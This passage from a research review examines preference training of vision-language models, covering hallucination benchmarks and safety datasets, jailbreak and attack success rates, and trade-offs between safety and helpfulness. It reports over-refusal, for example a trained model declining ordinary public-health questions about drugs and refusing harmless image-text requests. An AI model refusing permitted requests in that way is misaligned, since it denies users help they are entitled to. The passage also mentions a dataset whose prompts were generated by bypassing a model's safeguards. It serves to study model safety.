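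Hallucination rates can depend on how an evaluation counts objects. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) scored one set of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions in two ways. The rate was 14.4% when every object mention counted and 26.4% when each object counted only once per caption, because more than half of the mentions were repeats. The two published starting points for LLaVA-1.5-7B on Object HalBench, 12.7% in SynthAlign and 27.8% in RLAIF-V, are about as far apart, so a difference in counting could account for much of the gap.

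If SynthAlign's evaluation resembled RLAIF-V's, the correct baseline would be about 54.5% of answers containing a hallucination and 27.8% of mentions being false. SynthAlign would then have reduced these rates by about 25% and 11%. This is a guess, but it would fit the small change on AMBER much better than the published comparison does. In SynthAlign's own runs, increasing the training data from 2,000 to 12,000 pairs lowered the share of answers with a hallucination from 47.3% to 39.0%, and the share of false mentions from 35.9% to 23.6%.

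*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch. In its comparison, plain DPO raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's Object HalBench answers containing a hallucination from 54.7% to 58.1%, but cut the share of object mentions that were false from 26.5% to 7.2%. For both results to hold, faulty answers would need almost four times as many object mentions for each false one, yet AMBER coverage rose only from 50.1% to 55.5%. Several of the other LLaVA-1.5 figures are identical to those in the 2024 mDPO paper, so this table probably mixes set-ups too.

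### The results side by side

The table gives percentages before and after training. For Object HalBench and AMBER, "answers" is the share of answers that contain a hallucination, and "mentions" is the share of object mentions that are false. Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMHal-Bench before training ranged from 51.0% to 63.5%.

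| Method and base model | Object HalBench, answers | Object HalBench, mentions | MMHal-Bench | AMBER, answers | AMBER, mentions | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5 → 10.5 | 27.8 → 5.2 | 63.5 → 32.3 | – | 7.5 → 3.0† | 51.8 → 50.0† |
| RLAIF-V, OmniLMM-12B | 19.4 → 4.5 | 10.9 → 2.9 | 36.5 → 32.3 | – | – | – |
| RoVRM, best of eight, LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | – | 55.0 → 40.6 | 37.1 → 23.9 | – | 50.3 → 53.2 |
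| RoVRM, reinforcement learning, LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | – | 55.0 → 48.9 | 37.1 → 23.4 | – | 50.3 → 48.2 |
| DPO in the RoVRM study, LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | – | – | 37.1 → 22.2 | – | 50.3 → 49.6 |
| SynthAlign 9K, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.8* → 40.7 | 12.7* → 24.8 | 51.0* → 25.0 | – | 7.7* → 7.5 | 51.6* → 49.7 |
| SynthAlign 9K, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 11.7 → 14.0 | 6.8 → 8.5 | – | – | – | – |
| SynthAlign 12K, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 11.7 → 10.0 | 6.8 → 5.9 | – | – | – | – |
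| DPO in Zou and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT | 11.3 → 9.0 | 6.6 → 5.9 | 40.6 → 45.8 | 49.7 → 38.3 | 8.7 → 6.2 | 61.1 → 61.2 |
| DPO in Zou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL | 40.7 → 38.5 | 8.6 → 8.2 | 27.5 → 27.0 | 21.1 → 20.5 | 4.6 → 4.4 | 54.6 → 54.9 |

\* Probably copied from another paper. † Measured by Lee on the released model.

SynthAlign lists several earlier methods as versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with figures that match those in RLAIF-V's table. But that table lists RLHF-V at 13 billion parameters and Silkie, a model trained on GPT-4V's labels, at 10 billion. SynthAlign scores better than both, but these comparisons are partly between different base models.

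### Do the models hallucinate less because they say less?

RLAIF-V reduced the model's coverage by less than two points on AMBER, but the drop was much larger on ordinary MSCOCO photographs. Lee prompted LLaVA-1.5-7B and four trained versions of it to describe 500 of these photographs in detail. CHAIR-DPO's judge is a reward based on the CHAIR metric, so it penalises false objects directly. CSR has the model score its own answers with help from CLIP. HA-DPO needs no judge, because its developers insert hallucinations into the rejected answers.

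| Model | Words per caption | Object categories per caption | False mentions | Share of real objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.7 | 3.2 | 14.4% | 80.5% |
| RLAIF-V | 93.4 | 2.2 | 3.4% | 68.4% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77.6 | 2.1 | 3.9% | 65.1% |
| CSR | 75.1 | 2.2 | 5.5% | 66.0% |
| HA-DPO | 83.5 | 2.8 | 12.1% | 76.2% |

RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the untrained model's but name one fewer object category on average, a change that word counts would not show. When each category counts once per caption, the invented share falls from 26.4% to 7.4%. The average caption therefore lost about 0.7 invented categories, but also about 0.3 real ones.

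RLAIF-V's scoring rule may be partly responsible. An answer with twenty claims, three of them false, scores −3 and loses to an answer with three claims, two of them false, which scores −2. Correct claims add nothing to the score, and the judge never checks opinions. Keeping the chosen and rejected answers equally long stops the model from learning to write less, but the model can still learn to replace risky claims with comments or repetition.

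To find out how much of the gain could come from naming fewer objects, Lee made the untrained model stop earlier. A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token. Adding a constant $b$ to that token's score at every step makes the model stop sooner. Lee always let the model choose its most probable token, so there was no need to generate new captions for each value of $b$. The shortened caption is the original one, cut at the first step $t$ where

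$$\ell_t(\text{end}) + b \ \ge\ \max_{v \neq \text{end}} \ell_t(v),$$

with $\ell_t(v)$ the log-probability of token $v$.

Lee then chose $b$ so that the untrained model named the same share of real objects as the trained one, and compared their rates of false mentions. If $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ is the original difference between the models and $\Delta_S$ the difference that remains at equal recall, early stopping reproduces a share

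$$1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

of the gain. For RLAIF-V, the original difference was 11.0 points and 4.3 remained, so early stopping reproduced 61%. The corresponding figures were 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On 500 other photographs they were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO's gain was too small for a useful estimate.

On AMBER, early stopping reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain, because coverage had hardly fallen there. It reproduced 64% of CHAIR-DPO's gain and all of CSR's. RLAIF-V therefore reduces hallucination by more than saying less would, and how much more depends on the photographs. On the MSCOCO photographs, CSR also had a small extra effect: 1.3 points on the first 500, which is barely distinguishable from zero, and 2.5 points on the others.

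The trained models do not stop early, though. Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write longer captions to recover the missing objects, but this brought back only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, because about 95% of the added object mentions repeated objects already named in the caption. The untrained model's caption of the same photograph named about half of the missing categories. When Lee appended the objects the untrained model named with high confidence to their captions, all three models came within a point of the original recall on new photographs. RLAIF-V's share of false objects was still 5.2 points lower than the untrained model's.

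This loss matters more when the user needs a complete description. Liu and colleagues argue that omission is also a form of hallucination, because leaving an object out of a caption amounts to assuming that it isn't there. That stretches the usual meaning of the word, since a caption that doesn't mention a chair makes no false statement about it. But someone who asks for a detailed description does lose information.

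The gains nearly disappear when models are scored by F1, which combines the share of named objects that are real with the share of real objects named. In Lee's main test, none of the four trained models differed reliably from LLaVA-1.5-7B on F1. Liu and colleagues found that RLAIF-V lowered F1 on Object HalBench from 72.4 to 69.8 and raised it slightly on AMBER, from 65.0 to 65.8. F1 suits a user who minds omitted objects about as much as invented ones, but a user who minds invented objects much more would still prefer the RLAIF-V model.

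Training may also lower accuracy on tasks other than image description. Yu and colleagues report that RLAIF-V raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on MMStar, a multiple-choice test of general ability, from 33.3% to 35.4%. But Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on MMStar and three other general benchmarks fell by a total of 6.7 points, or about 1.7 points per benchmark.

A judge that scores accurate answers higher does not have to reduce coverage. When RoVRM picked the best of eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B without further training, coverage on AMBER rose from 50.3% to 53.2%. Reinforcement learning with the same judge gave almost the same hallucination rate but lowered coverage to 48.2%. The loss therefore seems to have come from the training, not from the judge strongly favouring sparse descriptions. DPO also lowered coverage by three points when Yu and colleagues (2025) used a classifier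 to pick pairs from the model's own samples. Picking the best of eight answers avoided this loss, but generating eight answers each time takes a lot of compute.

Liu and colleagues avoided a loss of coverage by labelling new answers throughout training. Their judge, a language model, scores 16 answers from the current policy against a reference answer, and they keep only pairs with a large score gap. An image generator then makes a picture that matches each rejected answer, and the policy is trained to give the chosen answer a lower probability with that picture than with the real one. Coverage rose from 50.0% to 51.1%, but 33.2% of Object HalBench answers still contained a hallucination, compared with 9.4% for RLAIF-V in the same tests.

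### Do the gains shrink on stronger models?

SynthAlign's gain disappears on LLaVA-1.6. Before training on the preference pairs, 11.7% of the model's Object HalBench answers contained a hallucination. Training on 9,000 pairs raised this to 14.0%, and training on 12,000 lowered it to 10.0%. If the test had the usual 300 answers, these rates correspond to 35, 42 and 30 answers with hallucinations, and chance could explain all of the differences.

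Whether the gain shrinks on LLaVA-1.6 depends on the benchmark. A rate of 11.7% leaves little room for improvement, but AMBER leaves much more. LLaVA-1.6, also called LLaVA-NeXT, describes more of each AMBER image than LLaVA-1.5 does, and about half of its descriptions contain a hallucination. Zou and colleagues found that plain DPO lowered this share from 49.7% to 38.3% without reducing coverage. *MCM-DPO* (2025) reports that a DPO variant designed for writing alt text, the descriptions that screen readers use, achieved a 42.6% relative reduction, to 27.9%.

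On Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, the reduction in hallucination was smaller on every benchmark. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, plain DPO lowered the share of answers with a hallucination by 2.2 points on Object HalBench, 0.6 on AMBER and 0.5 on MMHal-Bench, where half a point is less than one question out of 96. None of these changes is distinguishable from chance. Zou and colleagues' own loss, which also trains the model to favour a correct answer more strongly when the relevant part of the image is enlarged, did only a little better, lowering the share on Object HalBench from 40.7% to 35.8%.

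Four in ten of Qwen2.5-VL's Object HalBench answers contained a hallucination before training, so lack of room for improvement can't be the reason here. A more likely cause is that the rejected answers in a fixed dataset contain errors that a newer model doesn't make. Yu and colleagues give a similar explanation for a result on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's Object HalBench hallucination rate was 28.5% after training on the human-corrected RLHF-V pairs, whose errors came from other models, and 10.1% after training on its own answers to the same instructions, labelled claim by claim.

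OmniLMM-12B was also trained on its own answers, and its relative gain on Object HalBench was 77%, almost as large as the 81% for the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B. But OmniLMM improved by only about four questions on MMHal-Bench, and it is a 2024 model. Zou and colleagues compared training losses, so their results don't show what a good judge could achieve with fresh answers from Qwen2.5-VL.

Other results are mixed. Qiu and colleagues found that plain DPO reduced LLaVA-OneVision-7B's hallucination but also lowered its coverage. Ko and colleagues found an improvement for Qwen2-VL-2B on Object HalBench but not on AMBER. Some work on the newest open models has moved away from judge-labelled pairs. *SARGO* (2026) trains the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL using the model's own guidance and human annotations of what each image contains. It reports the share of real objects named alongside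 the hallucination rates.

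## Does training on judge-labelled pairs reduce unsafe outputs?

Training on judge-labelled pairs reduces unsafe outputs, sometimes almost entirely on tests that resemble the training data. Results on unfamiliar attacks are more mixed. Few studies check whether the trained model also refuses harmless requests, so a lower attack success rate doesn't always mean that the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

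### Silkie: a few safety pairs in a large dataset

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, on VLFeedback, the dataset labelled by GPT-4V, and named the result Silkie. DPO on the whole dataset made no significant difference to the model's safety. They attributed this to the small share of red-team prompts in the dataset (2.6%).

They then trained a second version on the red-team pairs alone. The table shows its scores on RTVLM, a red-team benchmark for vision-language models, where higher scores are safer. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

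| RTVLM task | Qwen-VL-Chat | After DPO on red-team pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 6.38 | 7.89 |
| Politics | 6.89 | 7.24 |
| CAPTCHAs | 7.44 | 8.31 |
| Jailbreaks | 2.14 | 5.31 |
| Average | 5.71 | 7.19 |

More than half of the total gain came from jailbreaks, where Qwen-VL-Chat had been very weak. Even after training, it did worse on them than LLaVA-1.5 did without any safety training (7.14). The red-team prompts came from the training portion of RTVLM. None appear in the test, but they cover the same four tasks, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

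The whole dataset includes the red-team pairs, so the model saw them in both runs. A shortage of safety pairs therefore can't fully explain why the first run failed. The other pairs probably outweighed the red-team pairs, since most reward detailed, helpful answers and don't train the model to decline requests.

Reducing hallucination did not reliably make models safer either. LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination, averaged 5.28 on RTVLM, compared with 6.26 for its starting model. HA-DPO and POVID, two methods that apply DPO to hallucination, raised LLaVA-1.5's average slightly, from 6.82 to 7.04 and 6.99 respectively.

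### Building SPA-VL

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *SPA-VL*, a much larger safety dataset. They defined 53 categories of harm and searched LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, for pictures related to each. For each picture, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision wrote a question that might draw out a harmful answer. Gemini 1.0 Pro then turned that question into a harder question and a statement, using a prompt that bypassed the model's safeguards. The training set has 93,258 prompts about 31,894 images. Another 7,000 prompts are for validation, and two test sets, HarmEval and HelpEval, have 265 each.

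The answers came from ten open models, Gemini, and Gemini with its safeguards bypassed. MD-Judge, an automatic safety classifier, flagged 4% of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers as unsafe and 49% of those from the bypassed Gemini, with the other sources in between. Zhang and colleagues used these rates to sort the sources into five groups. For each prompt, they drew two answers from different groups, which made one more likely to be clearly safer than the other.

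GPT-4V then compared the two answers in both orders. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if the verdicts matched, and dropped ties. When GPT-4V declined to judge because the material was harmful, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision chose instead. Gemini may therefore have labelled the answers to some of the most harmful prompts. It had also helped write the prompts and supplied some of the answers.

People agreed with GPT-4V on 94% to 98% of the pairs sampled from SPA-VL, depending on the type of prompt, compared with 71% of VLFeedback's red-team pairs. SPA-VL's pairs were probably easier to judge because the two answers came from models with different safety records.

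MD-Judge flagged 11.7% of the chosen answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. A chosen answer can be flagged because both answers in the pair were unsafe, because GPT-4V picked the wrong one, or because MD-Judge made a mistake.

These two percentages also limit how many pairs contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. Let $u$ be the share of pairs in which MD-Judge flagged both answers, which can be anything from 0 to 11.7%. The share with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one is then

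$$42.2\% - u,$$

or between 30.5% and 42.2%. In about half of the pairs (46% to 58%), MD-Judge considered both answers safe. Those pairs mostly teach the model which safe answer people would find more helpful, or slightly more harmless.

### How to weigh safety against helpfulness

VLFeedback and SPA-VL can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request, and one answer complies in full while the other is a short refusal. A judge might rate the first answer 5 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness to the image and 1 for ethics, and the refusal 2, 3 and 5. VLFeedback averages the three ratings, so the harmful answer ranks higher, with 3.67 against 3.33, and DPO would train the model to comply.

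SPA-VL instructs GPT-4V to pick the more harmless answer, and to consider helpfulness only if the two are equally harmless. The drawback is that even a tiny difference in harmlessness outweighs any difference in helpfulness, so a refusal could beat a careful, useful answer to a question that only sounds dangerous.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) takes a third approach, with separate models for helpfulness and harm. It uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. If $r$ is an answer's helpfulness score and $c$ its harm score, training seeks the policy that maximises

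$$\mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the most harm the developer will accept on average. In practice, the policy maximises $r - \lambda c$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ rises for as long as the average harm exceeds the limit. Suppose the harmful answer has $r = 5$ and $c = 4$, and the refusal has $r = 2$ and $c = 0$. The refusal wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.75. The exchange rate between helpfulness and harm thus adjusts during training, whereas VLFeedback's average fixes it in advance. But the limit applies to the average, so a policy can meet it and still give a harmful answer occasionally.

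### Results of training on SPA-VL

Zhang and colleagues trained three open models with DPO and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers. MM-SafetyBench presents harmful requests in four formats: as text alone, with a generated picture, with the key phrase written in an image, and with both. AdvBench is text-only, and its harder version adds an instruction that pushes the model to start by agreeing. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers before and after training.

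| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternLM-XComposer-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 20.54 → 0.60 | 16.22 → 1.04 | 14.29 → 1.64 |
| AdvBench | 98.08 → 0 | 5.40 → 0.19 | 1.92 → 0.38 |
| AdvBench, harder version | 99.81 → 0 | 97.88 → 0.38 | 72.73 → 4.61 |
| HarmEval | 44.15 → 0 | 26.04 → 0.75 | 7.55 → 3.02 |

The falls in LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers are too large to be explained by chance. Judging from the percentages, MM-SafetyBench had 168 requests in each format, so unsafe answers fell from 138 to 4 out of 672. On HarmEval they fell from 117 to 0 out of 265, although the true rate could still be about 1%.

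The tests have weaknesses, though. HarmEval covers the same 53 categories as the training data, and MD-Judge, which helped select the training answers, also scores the test answers. On MM-SafetyBench, GPT-4 classifies each answer as safe or unsafe from a prompt that includes the answer but not the request or the image. An irrelevant reply would count as safe, and GPT-4 could miss an answer that is dangerous only because of what the image shows.

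### Data scale and a comparison with reinforcement learning

The LLaVA-1.5 results above come from a run with about 30,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also tried other amounts of data, and compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm for which they trained a reward model on the same pairs. The last two columns give the share of HelpEval comparisons in which GPT-4V preferred the trained model's answer to its own, counting only prompts where both answers were safe. The other columns give the percentage of unsafe answers.

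| Pairs | MM-SafetyBench, DPO | MM-SafetyBench, PPO | HarmEval, DPO | HarmEval, PPO | HelpEval, DPO | HelpEval, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 24.1 | 19.0 |
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 26.0 | 41.9 | 35.7 | 28.6 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 10.2 | 42.9 | 48.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 40.9 | 67.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 52.1 |
| 90,000 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 71.0 |

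Most of the improvement came between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. Going from 30,000 to 90,000 pairs did not make the DPO model safer. Its unsafe answers rose from 4 to 10 on MM-SafetyBench and from 0 to 2 on HarmEval, though these increases may be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the trend as an effect of data scale, but the larger runs also trained for longer. Each run made one pass through its data, and the DPO runs used eight pairs per update, so the DPO model received about 125 updates from 1,000 pairs and 1,250 from 10,000. Training for ten passes on the smaller set, to match the number of updates, would show how much of the improvement depends on having more varied pairs.

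DPO needed less data than PPO to reduce unsafe answers, but PPO's answers were usually more helpful with at least 5,000 pairs. PPO's HelpEval score fell from 67.6% to 52.1% and then rose to 71.0% as the data grew, so single results on this test may be unreliable. PPO's general lead in helpfulness is still plausible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model makes it easier to balance harmlessness and helpfulness, though they did not test this explanation.

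### Why the answers need to differ in safety

Another experiment kept the number of pairs at about 10,000 but varied which models had written the answers. After training on answers from only the three safest models, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 65.4% of requests on the harder version of AdvBench. The rate was 60.8% with the five least safe models, 35.0% with a mixture of five relatively safe models, and 6.5% with all twelve. The full set also gave the lowest rate on MM-SafetyBench, at 2.5% compared with 6.6% to 9.7% for the others.

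Zhang and colleagues explain that a model needs to see both good and bad behaviour. Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimal policy supports this. If both answers in nearly every pair are refusals, refusing is about equally common among chosen and rejected answers, so the model learns little about when to refuse.

The HarmEval result for this experiment appears to contain a misprint. One table lists an unsafe-answer rate of 6.11% for the model trained on all twelve sources, which would make it worse than the model trained on five relatively safe ones. Two other tables list 0.38% for what seems to be the same run. With 265 prompts, 0.38% is one unsafe answer, while 6.11% doesn't correspond to a whole number of answers.

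Razin and colleagues found that DPO could make a text model less safe when most pairs contained two refusals. Training on SPA-VL did not have this effect, even though about half of its pairs contain two safe answers. LLaVA-1.5 complied with nearly every AdvBench request before this training, so there were few refusals for the training to remove. The answers in SPA-VL's pairs also came from different models, so they are likely to be less alike than two samples from the same model.

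### Human rankings in MM-RLHF

In *MM-RLHF*, people ranked the answers, and the reward model only set how strongly each pair affected training. The reward model's weak judgement of safety therefore couldn't change which answer in a pair was labelled as better.

Only 1,999 of the dataset's 29,997 prompts concern safety. They come from the earlier safety dataset VLGuard and from red-team material the researchers prepared. This is slightly fewer safety prompts than VLFeedback has, but a larger share of the total (6.7% against 2.6%). The models trained on the full mixture became safer, unlike Silkie. The higher share of safety prompts may have helped, as may the human labels and the stronger models that supplied the answers.

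The table gives attack success rates before and after training. "NSFW" stands for "not safe for work" and covers explicit or otherwise unsuitable material.

| Attack | InternVL2-1B | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially altered images | 56.0 → 50.0 | 54.0 → 35.0 | 37.0 → 40.0 |
| Cross-modal jailbreaks | 0.0 → 0.0 | 72.2 → 38.9 | 16.7 → 0.0 |
| Multimodal jailbreaks | 43.2 → 43.2 | 42.2 → 27.7 | 41.2 → 8.3 |
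| Typographic jailbreaks | 10.5 → 7.4 | 26.3 → 35.2 | 5.8 → 0.0 |
| NSFW text | 89.0 → 27.1 | 94.4 → 64.2 | 60.4 → 10.6 |
| NSFW images | 81.2 → 64.7 | 97.5 → 81.6 | 80.1 → 24.2 |
| Published average | 46.6 → 38.9 | 65.4 → 47.1 | 40.2 → 13.9 |

*MM-RLHF* reports a 57% reduction in unsafe behaviour, but its published averages give reductions of 17%, 28% and 65% for these models. The 17% figure, for InternVL2-1B, may be too low, because the six rates listed for that model after training average 32.1%, not the published 38.9%, which would make the reduction about 31%. Either way, the paper also claims that unsafe behaviour fell by at least half, and this is true only of the largest model.

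The average also gives equal weight to tests that may differ greatly in size. The results for cross-modal jailbreaks are all multiples of one eighteenth, so that test may contain only 18 requests. If so, the largest model's improvement from 16.7% to zero comes from three answers changing.

These results don't show how much the reward model contributed to safety, because the comparison is with the untrained models, not with ordinary DPO on the same human rankings.

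### Harm that depends on both the image and the text

Many of SPA-VL's prompts are harmful even without their images. One published example asks for unethical ways to make fake business cards. A model can learn to decline such requests from their wording alone. The near-total success on the text-only AdvBench is consistent with this.

Low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights, still brought LLaVA-1.5-7B's AdvBench rate down to zero when used for DPO on 30,000 SPA-VL pairs. But the model gave unsafe answers to 9.8% of MM-SafetyBench requests and 14.0% of HarmEval prompts. Under DPO, refusing a harmful text request seems easier to learn than handling one that comes with a picture.

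Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, designed a dataset so that a model needs the picture to tell whether a request is harmful. They started with text conversations published by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers. A program picked out a person, place or other entity in each request and found a matching picture. Qwen-VL-Chat then rewrote the request without naming the entity. For example, "How do I transport these items across the border?" is harmful if the picture shows illegal drugs and harmless if it shows a suitcase.

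Li and colleagues' dataset, MMSafe-PO, has 5,392 pairs for training and 275 for testing, after they discarded most of the candidates for poor quality. The labels come from people who judged the answers in the original text conversations and never saw the pictures or the rewritten requests. A label can therefore be wrong if the picture is ambiguous or the new wording changes the meaning.

The four datasets got their labels in different ways:

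| Training data | Safety material | Who ranked the answers |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback's red-team portion | 2,127 prompts | GPT-4V |
| SPA-VL | 93,258 pairs | GPT-4V, or Gemini if GPT-4V declined |
| MM-RLHF | 1,999 prompts | Human annotators |
| MMSafe-PO | 5,392 pairs | People, in the original text conversations |

Plain DPO on MMSafe-PO raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's test answers that GPT-4V rated safe from 61.5% to 82.2%. Unlike the grader for MM-SafetyBench in the SPA-VL experiments, GPT-4V received the image and the conversation as well as the answer. It also received the human-preferred and rejected answers as examples.

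### Blind Preference Optimization

Li and colleagues wanted the model to pay more attention to the image. Their method, Blind Preference Optimization (BPO), has the starting model answer each request without its picture. The resulting "blind" answer $y_b$ becomes a second rejected answer, alongside the one that people rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_b)\big).$$

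Here $\Delta_b$ is the blind answer's log-ratio. The method assumes that an answer written without the picture must be worse, rather than having a judge compare $y_w$ with $y_b$.

Before preference training, the model gave unsafe answers to 106 of 275 requests. It gave 49 after plain DPO and 30 after BPO, so BPO raised the share of safe answers from 61.5% to 89.1%. Li and colleagues report this as a 45% gain, which is the relative increase in safe answers; unsafe answers fell by 72%. Some other open models did as well or better without this training, including InternLM-XComposer2, which gave safe answers to 93.1% of the requests.

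It isn't clear that BPO works by making the model use the image. The chosen answers come from Anthropic's data and the blind answers from LLaVA, so the model could separate them by style. mDPO avoids this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the image. When Li and colleagues trained on the blind pairs alone, the share of safe answers was 61.1%, no better than before training, so the blind pairs helped only in combination with the human-labelled pairs. Part of the benefit may come from the extra loss term, which favours the chosen answer a second time in every update. Doubling the weight of the ordinary DPO loss would be a simple way to check.

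### Attacks unlike the training data

The effect of training on SPA-VL transferred well to some new request formats. Zhang and colleagues had kept images with more than five words out of the training data, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers to requests written in images fell from 38 out of 168 to one. The AdvBench results show similar transfer to text-only requests. These are fixed sets of requests, though, and an attacker can change tactics after seeing how the trained model responds.

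The safety gains from training on MMSafe-PO transferred less evenly. On HarmEval, LLaVA-1.5's rate of unsafe answers fell from 44.2% to 28.3% with DPO and 7.5% with BPO. On MM-SafetyBench, it fell only from 66.5% to 60.9% with DPO and 56.9% with BPO. BPO reduced the success rate of text-only requests about fraud from 74.7% to 8.4%, but when the key phrase was written in an image, the rate fell only from 72.7% to 55.2%.

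After BPO, the failure rate stayed above 80% in every format for legal, financial and health advice and for questions about government decisions. These categories keep the average high, although answering a health question is a much milder failure than giving instructions for fraud.

These figures do not show that GPT-4V's labels work better than human ones. SPA-VL's 5,000-pair run lowered the HarmEval rate to 1.9%, far below the 28.3% for DPO on MMSafe-PO, but HarmEval comes from the same project as SPA-VL and covers the same categories. The MM-SafetyBench results are even harder to compare. The two studies report starting rates of 20.5% and 66.5% for LLaVA-1.5, so they must have used different requests, different grading, or both.

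In *MM-RLHF*, the least familiar attacks were among the hardest to prevent. Training made LLaVA-OneVision-7B much more resistant to jailbreaks and unsuitable requests, but the success rate of attacks using adversarially altered images rose from 37% to 40%. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model became more resistant to altered images but less resistant to typographic jailbreaks. Training on one kind of attack therefore doesn't guarantee protection against another, even within the same model family.

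*Safety Mirage* (2025) offers a possible reason, arguing that fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour can teach a vision-language model to associate refusal with superficial features of the wording. Changing a single word in a harmful prompt may then get a harmful answer, and the model may refuse a harmless question that contains a word it associates with refusal. The argument concerns supervised fine-tuning, but a model trained with DPO could learn the same shortcut if refusals are the preferred responses mostly for prompts with certain words.

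### Do the trained models refuse too much?

One of SPA-VL's examples of success looks like over-refusal. The model is shown a picture about drug addiction and asked which illegal drugs are most likely to cause lasting physical and psychological harm. The original LLaVA-1.5 named three and described their health risks. After DPO, the model declined to give any information about illegal drugs or their consequences. The PPO version gave general advice about healthy living and support for addiction without naming a drug. Zhang and colleagues present both changes as reductions in harm, but the original answer is ordinary public-health information.

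The trained model's answers to HelpEval prompts improved as the training data grew, and it also did better on 100 helpful prompts from Anthropic's text data, so it did not become generally unhelpful. These tests don't rule out over-refusal, because neither concentrates on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where over-refusal is most likely.

SPA-VL training also reduced accuracy on some visual benchmarks. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score fell from 85.9% to 78.6% after DPO on 30,000 pairs, and to 82.8% after PPO. With DPO, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.0% on GQA but barely changed on SeedBench. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general ability did not decline significantly, but the seven-point drop on POPE after DPO is hard to dismiss, especially for a developer who also wants to reduce hallucination.

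The other studies leave the question open. For Silkie, Li and colleagues report that scores on MME, a test of perception, rose slightly after red-team training, from 1439.1 to 1450.9. This rules out a large loss of visual ability, but the test consists of ordinary yes/no questions that give a model little reason to refuse. *MM-RLHF* counts a higher refusal rate as better on its jailbreak tests, where every request is supposed to be harmful. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's refusal rate on multimodal jailbreaks rose from 62.0% to 88.3%, while its score for identifying risks in images fell from 82.0% to 76.0%. The model evidently did not need to recognise risks better to refuse more often. The two smaller models improved at identifying risks, so the decline was not general.

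Li and colleagues, who built MMSafe-PO, came closest to testing directly for mistaken refusals. They took ten harmful requests that LLaVA had handled correctly, kept the wording, and replaced each picture with a harmless one. The share of correct responses fell by 50% because the model kept treating harmless requests as dangerous. They call this "modality cheating", meaning that the model refuses because of the text and ignores the picture. Ten requests are too few for a reliable estimate, and the test took place before training. The main experiments after training measured only safety, so they don't show whether BPO made these mistaken refusals more or less common.

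Even a small rise in over-refusal can matter, because most requests to a typical assistant are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and training lowers the attack success rate from 20% to 1% but raises over-refusal from 1% to 3%. Out of a million requests, the model would give 190 fewer harmful answers and wrongly decline about 20,000 more harmless requests, or about 105 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be worthwhile to prevent severe harm, such as help with a weapon, but probably not to prevent a mildly offensive joke.

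## How much of the gain comes from the judge?

Few experiments isolate the judge's contribution, because studies that change the judge usually change the answers, the prompts or the loss as well. The comparisons that come closest suggest that good labels matter but that the source of the answers often matters at least as much.

### What a fair test keeps constant

A model trained on judge-labelled pairs can improve for reasons unrelated to the judge's verdicts. The candidate answers may come from a stronger model, the prompts may cover new material, and extra training can change the length and format of the answers. A fair test would keep the base model, prompts, candidate answers, pairing and number of updates the same, and change only which answer in each pair is labelled as chosen.

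The simplest control is to train a model on randomly labelled pairs. Random labels don't favour the better answers on average, so if this model also hallucinates less, the judge's choices can't be the reason. Razin and colleagues used this kind of control in their study of refusals and found that random choices did about as much damage as the reward model's.

A rule that needs no judge, such as always preferring the longer answer, is a stricter control. The judge's contribution is only the gain beyond what such a rule achieves.

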